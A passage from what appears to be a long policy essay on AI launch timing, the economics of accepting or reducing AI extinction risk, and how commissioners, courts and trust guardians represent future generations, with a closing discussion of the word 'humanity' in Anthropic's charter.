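As one reader pointed out, most of these are problems with failed pauses, and nobody would want a pause to work that way. But a government that starts a pause can't be sure it will succeed, so any comparison with the alternatives has to include the chance that the pause fails, just as it must include the chance of a failed launch.

Other dangers also continue during a delay. In the example, waiting ten years raises the chance of a safe launch from 80% to 85%, a relative improvement of about 0.6% a year. If other threats that a superintelligence would remove carry more than a 0.6% chance of extinction each year, waiting makes humanity less likely to survive. Counting future people then strengthens the case for launching now. Bostrom cites a model by Binder with a similar rule, that the best time to launch is when proportional progress on safety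 slows to the level of background risk.

People who agree that the far future matters enormously can disagree about a pause because they disagree about the other threats. One reader put the risk of nuclear war and similar disasters at perhaps 1% a year, but expected them to set humanity back by centuries without ending it. At a 0.1% yearly chance of extinction, humanity has about an 84% chance of surviving if the board delays the launch by ten years, compared with 80% if it launches now.

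Bostrom is most favorable to a pause in which the leading developer uses its lead to take extra precautions. Such a pause needs no new government powers and ends automatically when a competitor catches up. He estimates the current lead at only a few months, so the pause would be short. A government ban could last longer but brings more of the dangers he lists, and a strictly enforced international ban runs the greatest risk of becoming permanent.

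A board that gives future people substantial weight would want a long pause between building the system and fully deploying it, probably longer than the optimal pause in the paper's models, as long as the extra time makes the launch safer. It has less reason to build the system quickly. Much of the paper's case for speed rests on the patients who will die before the launch, and on the total view their deaths, though they count fully, are a small part of what is at stake. The board would need another reason to rush, such as a high risk from other threats or a careless competitor close behind.

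## How much present welfare to give up for a lower risk

The launch-date models measure gains and losses in years of life. But advanced AI might also make people much richer, and people can lower the risk by spending money as well as by waiting. Economists have tried to estimate how much risk the extra income would justify, and how much income people should give up to reduce it.

### Faster growth against extinction

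In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the Stanford economist Jones (2023) imagines a society that can switch on an AI that raises consumption by 10% a year, five times the usual American rate. Each year the AI runs, it has a 1% chance of killing everyone. The society decides in advance how many years to run it and, if it survives, keeps the standard of living it has reached. Jones calls the yearly risk "completely made up".

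Another year of growth is worth the danger until

v = g/δ,

where g is the growth rate, δ is the yearly risk, and v is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. With these numbers, g/δ is 10. In the United States a year of life is worth about $250,000 and yearly consumption is about $40,000 per person, so v is now about 6. Richer people will pay more to stay alive, so v rises as the AI runs. The society should switch the AI off when v reaches 10.

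How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. Jones calls this γ, and it plays the same role as η in the Ramsey formula for discounting. If γ is 1, utility is logarithmic, so every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being. Then v is 6 + ln c, where c is consumption relative to today's, and it reaches 10 when people are 55 times richer. That takes 40 years, during which the AI has a 33% chance of killing everyone.

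If γ is 2, well-being has an upper limit, however much people consume. The formula for v becomes 7c − 1, which reaches 10 when consumption is only 57% higher. The society runs the AI for four and a half years and accepts a 4% risk. If γ is 3, it stops after 2.4 years, at a risk of 2%. In a talk, *A.I. & Economic Growth*, Jones (2025) summarized the results for both values as "2% or less", which is a little low for a γ of 2. His intuition is that nobody needs a fourth flat-screen television, but people would like more years to enjoy the ones they have.

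The 33% figure is sensitive to the model's assumptions. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, g/δ falls to 5, which is below 6, and the society should never switch the AI on. The model also assumes that growth stops when the AI does. A forum post extending the model, *‘The AI Dilemma’*, adds ordinary growth of 2% a year, so people give up less by stopping the AI. With nearly logarithmic utility, the best running time then falls from 37 years to 15.

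Poorer people have more to gain from growth, so they have reason to accept more risk, but only if the growth reaches them. With a γ of 2, someone who consumes half the American average should want to run the AI for about 11 years and accept a risk of about 11%. Even if a developer that promises to benefit "all of humanity" ignores everyone born later, it can't assume that people alive today agree on how much risk to accept.

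### When AI also makes people live longer

In Jones's second model, which also appears in the published article, *The AI Dilemma* (Jones, 2024), society either adopts AI permanently or never adopts it. Adoption carries a one-time risk of extinction at the start. The table shows the working paper's figures for the highest risk worth taking, depending on the benefits AI brings if it goes well.

| γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption at once | 10% growth and half as many deaths each year |
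|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

Halving mortality has a large effect because it saves lives, as avoiding extinction does. Jones assumes that AI cuts the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5%, which doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200. He also discounts the future by 1% a year, after allowing for births. Adding the death rate to this discount rate makes the future worth 1/0.02, or 50 years of present welfare, without AI and 1/0.015, or about 67 years, with it. Even if extra consumption were worthless, it would make sense to accept any extinction risk below 25% in exchange for this gain.

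Giving future people more weight lowers the acceptable risk if AI only makes people richer, but can raise it if AI also helps them live longer. When Jones cuts the discount rate, the highest acceptable risk in exchange for infinite consumption falls from 7.1% to 3.1% with a γ of 2. If AI also halves mortality, the same cut raises the acceptable risk from 30% to 91%, because later generations would live longer too, and at a constant birth rate there would be more of them. In another of Jones's examples, there is no discounting and the same number of people are born each year. Doubling everyone's lifespan then doubles the population, so a supporter of the total view should accept a risk of up to 50%.

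That result holds only if the choice is now or never. Suppose humanity would last a million years and could get the same medicine safely by waiting a century. Launching now would then gain one century of longer lives out of 10,000, and the highest acceptable risk would fall from 50% to 0.005%. So concern for future people favors a dangerous launch only if there will be no safer opportunity later.

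Jones also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. He notes that many people disagree, and that counting extinction as worse would lower the acceptable risks.

### From the value of a life to a share of GDP

*How much should we spend to reduce A.I.'s existential risk?* (Jones, 2025) assumes that society will develop AI anyway and considers how much to spend on making it safer. Jones starts with the value of a statistical life, which US agencies put at about $10 million. This figure measures what people would pay to reduce small risks of death, not the price of any particular person. For example, if each of 10,000 people would pay $1,000 to avoid a one-in-10,000 risk of death, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one death on average.

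At the same rate, avoiding a 1% risk is worth 1% of $10 million, or $100,000 per person. That is more than annual US GDP per person, which is about $85,000. If the danger comes at some point in the next 20 years, people could spread the cost by paying about 5% of GDP a year. Jones points out that the United States gave up nearly 4% of GDP in reduced economic activity during Covid-19, when the risk of death was about 0.3%.

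However, people shouldn't pay $100,000 for precautions that barely work. Jones therefore models how the risk responds to spending. In his main case, AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone in ten years' time. Unlimited spending could remove half of that risk, and spending equal to one full year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. If *x* is the share of GDP that goes to safety each year, the remaining risk is

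0.5% + 0.5% × e^(−6.93x).

Society should keep spending to reduce the risk until the last dollar lowers it by an amount worth one dollar of present consumption. If the initial risk is 1% and a life is worth $10 million, that happens at 15.8% of GDP a year. Halving either number still leaves the best share at 8.3%.

In other cases it is best to spend nothing. Roughly, the first dollar is wasted if

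ξ × T × W < 1.

ξ is the fraction of the removable risk that a year's GDP would eliminate, T is the number of years until the danger arrives, and W is what people would pay to eliminate all the removable risk, in years of GDP. In the main case, the product ξTW is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6, or 3. If the initial risk is only 0.1%, or if precautions are one-fifth as effective, the product falls below 1 and people alive today are better off spending nothing on precautions.

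Since nobody knows the right inputs, Jones ran 10 million simulations, drawing them at random from wide ranges. He then repeated the simulations with some concern for later generations, adding as many future people as are alive today. He valued each future person's life at twice the remaining life of a 40-year-old American, because future people would have their whole lives ahead of them.

| | Present people only | With these future people |
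|---|---|---|
| Best share of GDP in the main case | 15.8% | 29.5% |
| Average best share in the simulations | 8.1% | 18.4% |
| Simulations in which at least 1% is best | 65.1% | 84.2% |
| Simulations in which nothing is best | 33.1% | 15.0% |

Jones attributes the 29.5% to tripling the value at stake, but exactly tripling it gives about 27%. The calculation gives 29.5% if it reduces the value of present lives to account for the ten years that will have passed before the danger arrives, but leaves the value of future lives unchanged. The difference is small and doesn't affect his conclusion.

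The simulations show that the case for large spending doesn't depend on a single favorable assumption. They don't show a 65% probability that spending 1% of GDP is right, because Jones chose the input ranges himself. He treats every level of effectiveness from 0% to 99% as equally likely, without evidence of how well safety spending works. In the January 2025 draft, he called spending at least 1% "optimal" in most scenarios, but in the abstract of the chapter he later published, he wrote that such spending "can be justified".

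In the United States, 1% of GDP is about $300 billion a year, so the calculation is about how much a whole society should spend, not how much a single company should. In his talk, Jones said that AI companies do not bear the risks they create for everyone else, and asked whether governments should tax AI chips and use the money to subsidize safety.

### Whether people value extinction this way

The United States spends much less on preventing asteroid strikes than the value of a statistical life would suggest. In *Existential AI risk*, a published comment on Jones's paper, Chevalier (2025) estimates that $3 billion of American spending reduced the ten-year risk of an asteroid wiping out the US population by about 0.0012 percentage points. That saves roughly 4,000 American lives on average, at a cost of about $750,000 each. Jones's method would have justified spending ten times as much per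 life.

One explanation is that people think extinction is less bad than the sum of all the individual deaths. Another is that they care a great deal but can't judge tiny risks. The second seems more likely, since Chevalier also cites a survey in which only 9% of Americans opposed asteroid defense by NASA. Either way, government spending is weak evidence of how much spending citizens' interests would justify.

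Chevalier also points out that one country's spending protects every other country, so each has a reason to let the others pay. The problem could be worse with AI, because a country that slows its own development may lose business to countries that take more risks.

In *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*, Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, doubts that safety spending can be separated from the pace of AI development, because most proposed precautions would also slow development. If so, safety would mean delayed cures and lost growth as well as spending on researchers' salaries. Lashkari also compares the proposal with American spending on climate change, which is about 0.6% to 1.2% of GDP. Spending 1% of GDP on AI safety would be a huge increase, but countries have spent that much on a long-term danger before.

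### What ordinary cost-benefit analysis supports

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley start from specific precautions instead of a share of GDP. They consider a ten-year American program that would cost up to $400 billion and include vaccines, wastewater monitoring for new diseases, steps to prevent nuclear war, and AI safety research. They assume it would cut 0.1 percentage points from the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least 5 billion people.

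With fewer than 9 billion people in the world, such a catastrophe would kill at least five-ninths of Americans. The program would therefore save at least 181,500 American lives on average. At $7 million each, the low end of the government's range, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Shulman and Thornley assume that the whole benefit arrives after ten years and discount it at 7% a year, which reduces it to $646 billion. About 80% of the years of life saved would belong to Americans alive today, so they alone would gain about $517 billion, which is still more than the program's cost.

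The weakest part of the argument is the 0.1-point reduction, which is a judgment rather than a measurement. But the other assumptions are cautious, and the benefits to present Americans alone would still cover the program's cost if the reduction were about 0.08 points. With a 0.5-point reduction, a more typical value of life and a 3% discount rate, the benefits would be more than 20 times the cost.

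Shulman and Thornley set aside at most $10 billion of the program for AI safety and governance over the decade, while spending 1% of GDP over the same decade would come to about $3 trillion. Shulman and Thornley estimate the cost of existing proposals, whereas Jones calculates how much would be worth spending if money kept reducing the risk as his formula assumes. Present people's interests support a large increase in spending under either approach, but it is far from clear that anyone knows how to spend trillions of dollars usefully on AI safety.

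Both papers avoid relying on longtermism, the view that we should give great weight to how the distant future goes. Shulman and Thornley think the usual longtermist argument would justify too much. If it would be an overwhelming loss for later generations never to exist, a government should accept extreme sacrifices for tiny reductions in risk. Voters would remove a government that made such sacrifices, for example by paying researchers to stay away from slightly dangerous technologies, or by cutting pensions and medical care to fund underground colonies.

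Jones's formula illustrates the problem. Suppose that the future contains 10¹⁴ people, the estimate for a humanity that stays on Earth for about a million years, and that each counts as much as the future people in his example. The optimal level of spending is then absurdly high, but the extra spending achieves very little.

| Who counts | Best share of GDP each year | Remaining risk of extinction |
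|---|---|---|
| Present people | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| Also as many future people as are alive today | 29.5% | 0.56% |
| Also 10¹⁴ future people | About 93% | 0.50% |

Shulman and Thornley make a similar point without the formula. They argue that a government guided by ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reduce existential risk almost as much as a longtermist one, because it would already fund the best precautions, and each precaution leaves less risk for the next to reduce. If safer research and better monitoring would each halve a 1% risk from engineered diseases, the first would lower it by 0.5 percentage points and the second by only 0.25.

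This is persuasive for research and monitoring, where the cheapest options come first, but less so for a delay, because each further year might make a launch substantially safer while more patients die waiting. The argument about voters also applies differently to a company. A developer can spend its own money on people in the year 3000 without asking the public, but if it delays a cure, some of the harm falls on patients who never agreed to wait.

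### How the risk of extinction makes people impatient

If people come to believe that extinction is likely, they may care less about preparing for the future. *The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) compares two reasons to discount a later benefit: the person making the sacrifice may die first, or everyone may die.

A selfish person treats the risk of dying individually and the risk of extinction alike. If *m* is the yearly chance of dying individually and *M* is the yearly chance of extinction, a benefit next year counts (1 − *m*)(1 − *M*) times as much as the same benefit this year. But for someone who cares equally about all their descendants, births can make up for individual deaths, though not for extinction. If the family stays the same size, only the factor 1 − *M* remains.

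Suppose a family of this kind considers an investment that will pay off in 50 years. It counts the benefit at 95% of its full value if it thinks the risk of extinction is 0.1% a year, but at only 36% if it comes to believe the risk is 2% a year. Growiec and Prettner conclude that acknowledging the danger can make people less willing to invest in preventing it, and that caring more about descendants does not remove the effect.

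Growiec and Prettner's conclusion seems to conflict with Jones's, since in his model doubling the initial risk from 0.5% to 1% raises the best level of spending from 8.3% of GDP to 15.8%. The difference is that the society in Jones's model spends directly on lowering that risk. Growiec and Prettner allow an exception for this case, because people who believe a precaution will work can approve it and expect a longer future as a result.

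That is a large exception, because lowering the risk is the whole purpose of safety work. The paradox is stronger when a precaution will help only decades from now, or when people doubt that anything will help. The paper shows how impatience could follow from a few assumptions, but it does not test whether people who worry about extinction save less or vote against long-term projects.

### Decisions that depend on future people

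An inexpensive safety test with a reasonable chance of preventing a catastrophe is worth running for the sake of present people alone, so a board considering one doesn't need to decide whether "humanity" includes people born after 2100. The same is true of a government deciding whether to spend more on AI safety. When Shulman and Thornley wrote, the world was spending less than $100 million a year on preventing an AI catastrophe, so even $10 billion over a decade from one country would have been a large increase.

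Counting future people matters more for precautions that are barely worthwhile. In about 18% of Jones's simulations, spending nothing is best for present people, but some spending becomes worthwhile if we also count as many future people as are alive today. Similarly, a well-stocked refuge would save hardly anyone alive today, but the few survivors could rebuild civilization. Shulman and Thornley would have governments fund refuges only as far as citizens are willing to pay for them out of moral concern. They think an average of $5 a year per American, or $1.65 billion in total, would be enough for extensive refuges.

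Anyone with a fixed safety budget must also decide which dangers to put first. Shulman and Thornley cite Ord's estimates of a 5% chance of full-scale nuclear war this century but only a 0.1% chance that nuclear war permanently destroys humanity's potential. Preventing nuclear war is thus an excellent way to save present people, but a longtermist might move some of the money to AI or engineered diseases. A developer faces a similar choice if it can reduce either a 10% risk that criminals use its model to kill a billion people or a 1% risk that the model kills everyone. The first danger would kill 100 million present people on average and the second 80 million, so the first is slightly worse if only present people count, but the second is probably far worse if possible people count too.

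Whether to delay a launch depends even more on who counts, because present people can lose a great deal by waiting, as in the earlier example of a ten-year delay. In the forum post that extends Jones's model, a lower discount rate, which gives later years more weight, favors longer pauses.

Present people's interests give the least guidance on a slow lock-in. Jones, like Shulman and Thornley, puts a price on the risk of death, so a tyranny that develops after 2100 and kills nobody now alive doesn't count in their main calculations. Lashkari asks whether an AI catastrophe might concentrate power instead of killing people, but that would matter to present people mainly if it happened in their lifetimes. If a board delays a launch for a year to cut the chance of such a tyranny from 3% to 2%, it can't justify the delay with the value of a statistical life. It has to count the interests of people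 in the next century directly, unless present people would pay to protect them.

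## Commissioners, courts and guardians for future generations

A board that delays an AI launch to prevent a tyranny after 2100 is acting for people who can't tell it what they want. Only a proxy, meaning a person, body or device that speaks on their behalf, can represent them. Governments, courts and families have used proxies for the unborn, and some of these proxies have existed long enough to have a track record.

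### Whether anyone can represent the unborn

In *The Concept of Representation* (1967), the political theorist Hanna Pitkin examined two simple tests of whether someone is a representative. The first is whether the people represented have authorized that person to act for them, as voters do at an election. The second is whether the representative must answer to them afterwards. Unborn people cannot authorize anyone or hold anyone to account. By the time someone born in 2100 is old enough to judge a decision made in 2026, the person who made it will probably be dead.

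Pitkin found both tests incomplete because they cover how representation begins and ends but not what a representative should do in between. Pitkin defined representing as "acting in the interest of the represented, in a manner responsive to them". An official can try to act in the interest of people born in 2100 but can't respond to them. Pitkin also thought that the people represented must be capable of judging and acting for themselves, since otherwise the official is only taking care of them. By that standard, a commissioner for future generations is more like a guardian than a member of parliament.

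The usual reply is that guardians and trustees have obligations too. A trustee who manages money for a baby gets no instructions from the baby, but the trust has a stated purpose, and a court can check whether the trustee's reasons fit it. A law can likewise give a public body a purpose and require it to publish its reasons for a parliament or an auditor to check. This is weaker than an election in which the people affected can vote, because everyone who does the checking is alive now, but it still rules out some conduct, such as taking a bribe or ignoring evidence.

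The objection to this reply is that "the interests of future generations" is so broad a purpose that the people running the body will interpret it according to their own opinions. A commissioner can cite future people's interests to oppose nuclear power because of the waste or to support it because of the climate, depending on their own view, and will never hear from the people they represent.

The foreword to Future Generations Wales' *Future Generations Annual Report 2025-2026* (2026) gives some support to the objection. It opens with a message from Ameerah, an imaginary ten-year-old living in 2050, invented by the office of Derek Walker, the Welsh commissioner. She thanks the people of today: "Because you were bold, the air is clean." Walker then says he made every recommendation with Ameerah in mind, including those on fair pay and access to culture, and his office has her approve of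 them all.

Some guesses about future people are much safer than others. We know that people in 2150 won't want poisoned water or rulers they can never remove, even if we don't know what music they will like. A proxy therefore has a stronger case when it asks the present generation to avoid such harms or to leave a choice open than when it takes sides in a dispute about values. One of Wales's official goals is a thriving Welsh language. Some people in 2150 may wish their schools had taught something else, but a language that dies out is hard to revive, so keeping it alive also preserves a choice.

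Electing the proxies would not make them accountable to future generations. In the 1990s the political theorist Andrew Dobson suggested that the environmental movement could elect members of parliament to act for future generations, but those members would answer to the environmentalists who elected them.

### Israel: time to write an opinion

The Knesset, Israel's parliament, created a Commission for Future Generations in 2001. A special parliamentary committee chose the commissioner and the Speaker appointed him, according to a paper from the World Future Council (2016), a foundation that campaigns for such institutions. The only commissioner was Shlomo Shoham, a judge who had been legal adviser to the Knesset's Constitution, Law and Justice Committee and knew in detail how bills became law.

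Shoham could examine any bill or regulation that he thought might harm future generations, speak about it in committee and attach a written opinion to it. He also had extensive rights to information and could initiate bills. FDSD's *Knesset Commission for Future Generations* (2017), an account by a British charity that studies democracy and sustainability, suggests that the power to delay mattered more than any of these. That power came from the Commission's right to enough time to prepare its opinion.

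A request for more time carried weight because parliaments work to a timetable. If a government needs a bill passed before the session ends in two weeks, a request for another month could kill it. Ministers therefore had a reason to settle with Shoham beforehand. This is presumably why the World Future Council argued, according to NCSDs' *National Commission for Future Generations*, that the Commission had an informal veto over law-making.

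The Commission lasted for one term because the Knesset did not replace Shoham when his term ended in 2006. A 2013 report by the UN Secretary-General on solidarity between generations said this was because members of the Knesset objected to the cost and felt that the Commission had too much authority to interfere in their work.

### Hungary: from commissioner to deputy

Hungary gave future generations an ombudsman, an official who investigates complaints against public bodies. Sándor Fülöp, an environmental lawyer, held the post from May 2008 to August 2012, according to Lotherington's interview with him. His office was independent and ranked alongside three others, which the Library of the Hungarian Parliament lists as the commissioners for civil rights, minority rights and privacy. It dealt with complaints from the public and could start legal proceedings.

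A new constitution merged these offices from January 2012 and made Fülöp a deputy to a single Commissioner for Fundamental Rights. There were ordinary reasons for the merger, since one office costs less than four and many European countries have only one, but it also suited a government that was centralizing power. Converge, a sustainability research project, found that Fülöp was left with a staff of four. He submitted his resignation on 29 August 2012, according to the International Ombudsman Institute's *Deputy Commissioner leaves Office*. *The Role of the Ombudsman*, published by the ombudsman's office (AJBH), connects his departure with the merger.

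The post of deputy still exists and is well protected in some respects. Gyula Bándi, a professor of environmental law, needed the votes of two-thirds of all members of parliament for his six-year term. Daily News Hungary's *Environmental lawyer Bandi elected as green ombudsman* reported that he won by 178 to 5. But the Commissioner nominates the deputy, whose powers are weaker than Fülöp's were at first. FDSD explains that the deputy's main powers are to give opinions on draft laws and to help examine petitions from the public, which can lead to a review by the Constitutional Court.

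A deputy also depends on the reputation of his office. According to Daily News Hungary's *Hungarian Ombudsman demoted by his foreign colleagues*, the international federation of human rights institutions later downgraded the Hungarian office from "A" to "B" status for failing to address important issues, and the office lost its vote in the federation as a result. The complaint was about human rights in general, not Bándi's work.

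Converge judged that the original office had only a limited effect on legislation. Hungary's constitution may have had more effect. It obliges the state and everyone else to preserve natural resources for future generations, and in 2018 the Constitutional Court struck down a bill that would have let people drill wells without a permit. The protection worked because Hungary's president, who had the power to refer the bill to the court, chose to do so.

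### Wales: advice without sanctions

Under the Well-being of Future Generations (Wales) Act 2015, 55 public bodies, including the Welsh Government, must try to meet present needs "without compromising the ability of future generations to meet their own needs". *The Well-being of Future Generations Act* (Minnis, 2026), a briefing for the Senedd (the Welsh parliament), explains that Welsh ministers appoint a commissioner for seven years after consulting a Senedd committee. Sophie Howe served from 2016 to 2023, and Derek Walker took over in March 2023.

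The commissioner advises public bodies and can make recommendations, which they must take all reasonable steps to follow. The commissioner's strongest power is to conduct a "section 20 review" of how well a body is safeguarding future generations. Howe carried out two, one on what public bodies buy and one on the Welsh Government. Walker announced his first in July 2026, more than three years into his term. It covers energy policy, as Business News Wales' *Wales Must Act Now on Energy for People and Planet* (2026) reported.

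The economist Calvin Jones told a Senedd inquiry that the commissioner's office receives £1.6 million a year to guide a public sector that spends almost £30 billion. The inquiry's report, the Senedd Equality and Social Justice Committee's *Fit for the Future?* (2026), explains that an accounting rule also stops the commissioner from saving unspent money to pay for section 20 reviews. Because the government funds him, ministers could make it harder for him to investigate them simply by leaving the rule in place. The committee called the situation "unacceptable" and wants the Senedd to take over his appointment and budget by early 2029.

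On the Act as a whole, the committee found good practice in some places but little change across the system. Wales's Auditor General had reached a similar view in 2025. Climate Cymru, a campaign group, complained of "tick-box exercises", and the Institute of Welsh Affairs warned of "future-generations washing", in which officials use the Act's vocabulary and carry on as before. Walker himself told the committee that Wales is not on track to meet the Act's goals. But Moritz von Knebel, who compared institutions for future generations in many countries in 2023, judged that the Welsh commissioner worked best, which is consistent with these criticisms if the other institutions are weaker still.

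The Act's effects are hard to determine. In 2019 the Welsh Government dropped a plan for a new stretch of the M4 motorway that Howe had opposed. This may be the best-known decision in the Act's favor, but the road was also very expensive, and ministers might have dropped it anyway. In October 2026, ahead of another announcement about the M4, Walker urged ministers not to take Wales "backwards" (Future Generations Wales, *Don't take Wales backwards, warns Future Generations Commissioner for Wales*).

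Witnesses disagreed most about enforcement. Several pointed out that nobody has successfully used the Act to challenge a public body's decision. Campaigners tried to use it against planning permission for fast-food outlets and failed. Caer Smyth, a legal academic, thought that courts could enforce some of the duties, but these mostly require public bodies to take the long term into account. A council that considered people in 2100 and then ignored their interests might well have complied. Delaware's balancing duty has much the same weakness.

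The committee wants the next government to consider letting the commissioner bring legal challenges. The Senedd's *Landmark Future Generations Act failing to deliver the change it promised* (2026) quotes the committee's chair asking for "real teeth". Health bodies and at least one council preferred the present approach. They feared that officials who now ask the commissioner for help would start treating him as an opponent and do only the legal minimum. That could happen, but even a rarely used power can have an effect. Shoham's power to delay bills probably made ministers more willing to consult him.

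On 21 November 2026, Walker called for a pause on approving new AI data centers in Wales until national guidance and safeguards are in place, according to Price (2026), in *Future Generations Commissioner calls for pause on all AI data centres*. His latest annual report has a chapter on AI, and on an older page the Future Generations Commissioner for Wales warned that AI, robots and computers might eliminate around 35% of British jobs. These concerns are mainly about land, energy and work, and many of the people affected are already alive. Walker can't impose the pause. The Act also applies only to public bodies, so even a much more powerful commissioner would have no say over when a company in California launches a model.

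### Delay, information and secure tenure

| | Israel | Hungary | Wales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the proxy | A parliamentary committee and the Speaker | Two-thirds of parliament | Ministers, after consulting a committee |
| Length of term | Five years served | Six years | Seven years |
| Strongest power | Time to give an opinion on a bill | Legal proceedings until 2012, mainly opinions since | Formal reviews and recommendations |
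| Money and staff | Members of parliament objected to the cost | Four staff after the merger | £1.6 million a year |
| What happened | Closed after one term | Became part of a larger office | Still operating after ten years |

Delay seems to have given these bodies the most influence for the least formal authority of any power they had. It also suits a proxy because it requires only a good reason for others to reconsider a bill, while a veto would require the proxy to be right about what future people want. Living representatives still make the final decision. In 2009, the philosopher Kristian Skagen Ekeli proposed letting a third of a legislature postpone, until after the next election, a bill that might seriously harm later generations. Postponement also has drawbacks, and when the bill would save lives, they fall on people alive now.

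The power to delay a decision is of little use to a proxy that learns about the decision too late. Shoham's rights to information let him study a bill while members could still change it. Welsh public bodies don't have to send Walker their plans and annual reports, and he has asked for a law requiring them to. He also told the Senedd committee that assessing the bodies' progress is "impossible" because each sets its objectives in its own way.

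Secure tenure protected these officials better than it protected their offices. Hungary's parliament couldn't easily have dismissed Fülöp, but it reorganized his office while he held it. The Knesset didn't need to dismiss Shoham, because it could wait for his term to end. A Welsh commissioner serves seven years, longer than a Senedd term, which has just been shortened from five years to four, but ministers still decide his budget.

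The body that could obstruct legislation lasted five years, and the one that mostly gives advice has lasted ten. Three cases can't establish a pattern, particularly since Hungary's government was changing many institutions at once. Still, the people a proxy obstructs have an obvious motive to weaken it. A proxy with real power probably needs funding they can't cut and a rule that makes the post hard to abolish.

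### Living plaintiffs in court

Lawsuits appear to offer another way to represent the interests of future people. Krajnyák (2023), in *The Role and Activity of the Deputy Commissioner for Fundamental Rights*, counts *Oposa v. Factoran* in the Philippines and *Neubauer v. Germany* among the most prominent cases of this kind. A person needs standing to sue, which usually means that the dispute affects their own rights or interests.

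*Oposa* goes furthest in recognizing future generations. A group of Filipino children and their parents asked a court to make the environment secretary, Fulgencio Factoran, cancel the country's logging licenses. They relied on a constitutional right to a balanced and healthful ecology. A trial judge dismissed the case, but in 1993 the Supreme Court allowed it to continue, holding that the children could sue "for themselves, for others of their generation and for the succeeding generations".

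The legal scholar Dante Gatmaytan later called this a Pyrrhic victory. The children were alive and had a right to a healthy environment themselves, so the court could have let them sue without mentioning anybody unborn. The case went back to the trial court, but the plaintiffs did not pursue it, so no judge canceled any licenses. The decision shows that a supreme court can accept living people as representatives of later generations, but not what such representatives could win if their interests differed from those of the people they represent.

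In *Neubauer*, decided in 2021, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court said explicitly that unborn people have no individual rights that anyone could enforce for them. The plaintiffs, who included the young climate activist Luisa Neubauer, relied on their own rights. German law allowed so many emissions before 2030 that the country would have needed drastic cuts afterwards, and the court reasoned that those cuts could restrict almost every kind of freedom within the lifetimes of people who were young in 2021.

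Germany's constitution makes the state responsible for protecting the natural foundations of life for future generations. The court took that duty seriously when it judged the law, but the duty alone gave nobody standing, and two environmental associations could not sue as advocates for nature. The plaintiffs who had standing partly won. Within months, parliament moved its target for climate neutrality from 2050 to 2045, which should also help people born much later.

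In a similar case, *Held v. Montana*, sixteen young people challenged a state law that barred agencies from considering greenhouse gas emissions when reviewing projects. Montana's constitution requires the state to maintain a clean and healthful environment "for present and future generations", and in December 2024 the state's Supreme Court upheld the plaintiffs' victory six to one. They had standing because of harms they were already experiencing, such as wildfire smoke and drought damage to a family ranch. The words "future generations" strengthened their argument, but no future person was a party to the case.

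In all three cases, children who were already alive had claims of their own, and later generations benefited because their interests overlapped with the children's. That overlap doesn't extend to harms that would come after the children's lifetimes. The youngest plaintiff in Montana was five at the trial and could easily be alive in 2100. A child of that age might use the reasoning in *Neubauer* to object to a government policy that risked a tyranny in 2080, but would have a much harder time objecting to one that risked a tyranny in 2180. All three lawsuits were also against governments and relied on constitutions, which generally give citizens little direct protection against private companies.

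### Guardians for unborn heirs

Trust law has long taken account of people who don't exist yet. Suppose a man leaves shares in trust. His daughter Anna receives the income for life, and her children receive the shares when she dies. Anna has one adult son, Ben, and may have more children. The trustees ask a court for permission to sell the shares and buy riskier investments that pay a higher income. Anna would gain at once, but her children might inherit much less.

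The court can appoint a guardian ad litem, a guardian for the purposes of the lawsuit. The guardian, usually a lawyer, examines the proposal, questions the trustees and argues for the children who haven't been born. Those children can't complain about the guardian's work, but the standard for it is fairly clear because their interest is a share of a particular sum of money.

Alternatively, the law may let Ben stand in for his future siblings, which lawyers call virtual representation. Under the Uniform Trust Code, a model law that most American states have adopted in some form, Ben can represent them only if his interest in the question is substantially identical to theirs and doesn't conflict with it. If he can, the result binds them too. Ben would represent them well on the riskier investments, since he also wants the shares to keep their value, but badly if the trustees proposed to divide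 everything among the children already born.

Edmund Burke used the same phrase in the eighteenth century for towns such as Birmingham, which had no members of parliament but shared interests with towns that did. His idea, which Pitkin discusses at length, has the same limit as the rule about Ben. It fails when interests diverge, which is when people most need someone to speak for them.

Neither method fully protects the unborn. The Uniform Trust Code lets a representative consider the general benefit to living members of the family, so a guardian might give up some of an unborn child's money to end a family quarrel. In *Re Holt's Settlement* (1968), an English judge approved a change to a trust despite a small chance that a child born soon afterwards would be worse off, reasoning that an adult would be prepared to take that sort of risk. This reasoning is sensible for an inheritance but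 less reassuring when the risk is large and nobody can undo the outcome.

The guardian can represent Anna's later children despite the non-identity problem. Selling the shares might change which child Anna has, but the guardian represents whoever is born, much as a college can make a promise to whoever is its poorest student.

These methods would be harder to use for humanity as a whole. A guardian ad litem needs a lawsuit and an unborn beneficiary with a claim, and Anthropic's Trust has no beneficiaries. But the test for virtual representation is also useful outside trusts. A 20-year-old today could speak fairly well for people born in 2100 about whether a company should test its models for hidden loyalties to a would-be dictator, since both would suffer under the dictatorship. Their interests may conflict over whether to delay a cure for aging by ten years, because only the 20-year-old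 could die waiting. A trust lawyer would want someone else to speak for the people of 2100 on that question.

### The UN Declaration and the European strategy

In September 2024 world leaders adopted the United Nations' *Declaration on Future Generations*, promising to safeguard the needs and interests of future generations. The declaration defines them as those "that do not yet exist, and who will inherit this planet". This excludes children alive today, whom politicians often include when they talk about the future.

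The definition fits reading 2 of "humanity", which covers whoever lives later, better than reading 3, because possible people who never exist will not inherit anything. Taken literally, it also leaves out everyone whom extinction would prevent from being born, and the Declaration doesn't mention extinction. The Declaration does commit governments to "mitigate the associated risks" of new technologies, but it doesn't describe those risks.

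The Declaration is ambiguous evidence of what "humanity" means in a company's charter. Governments evidently consider it normal to make promises to people who don't exist yet. But they also chose to name future generations separately, which makes Anthropic's omission of them slightly stronger evidence that its language doesn't include them.

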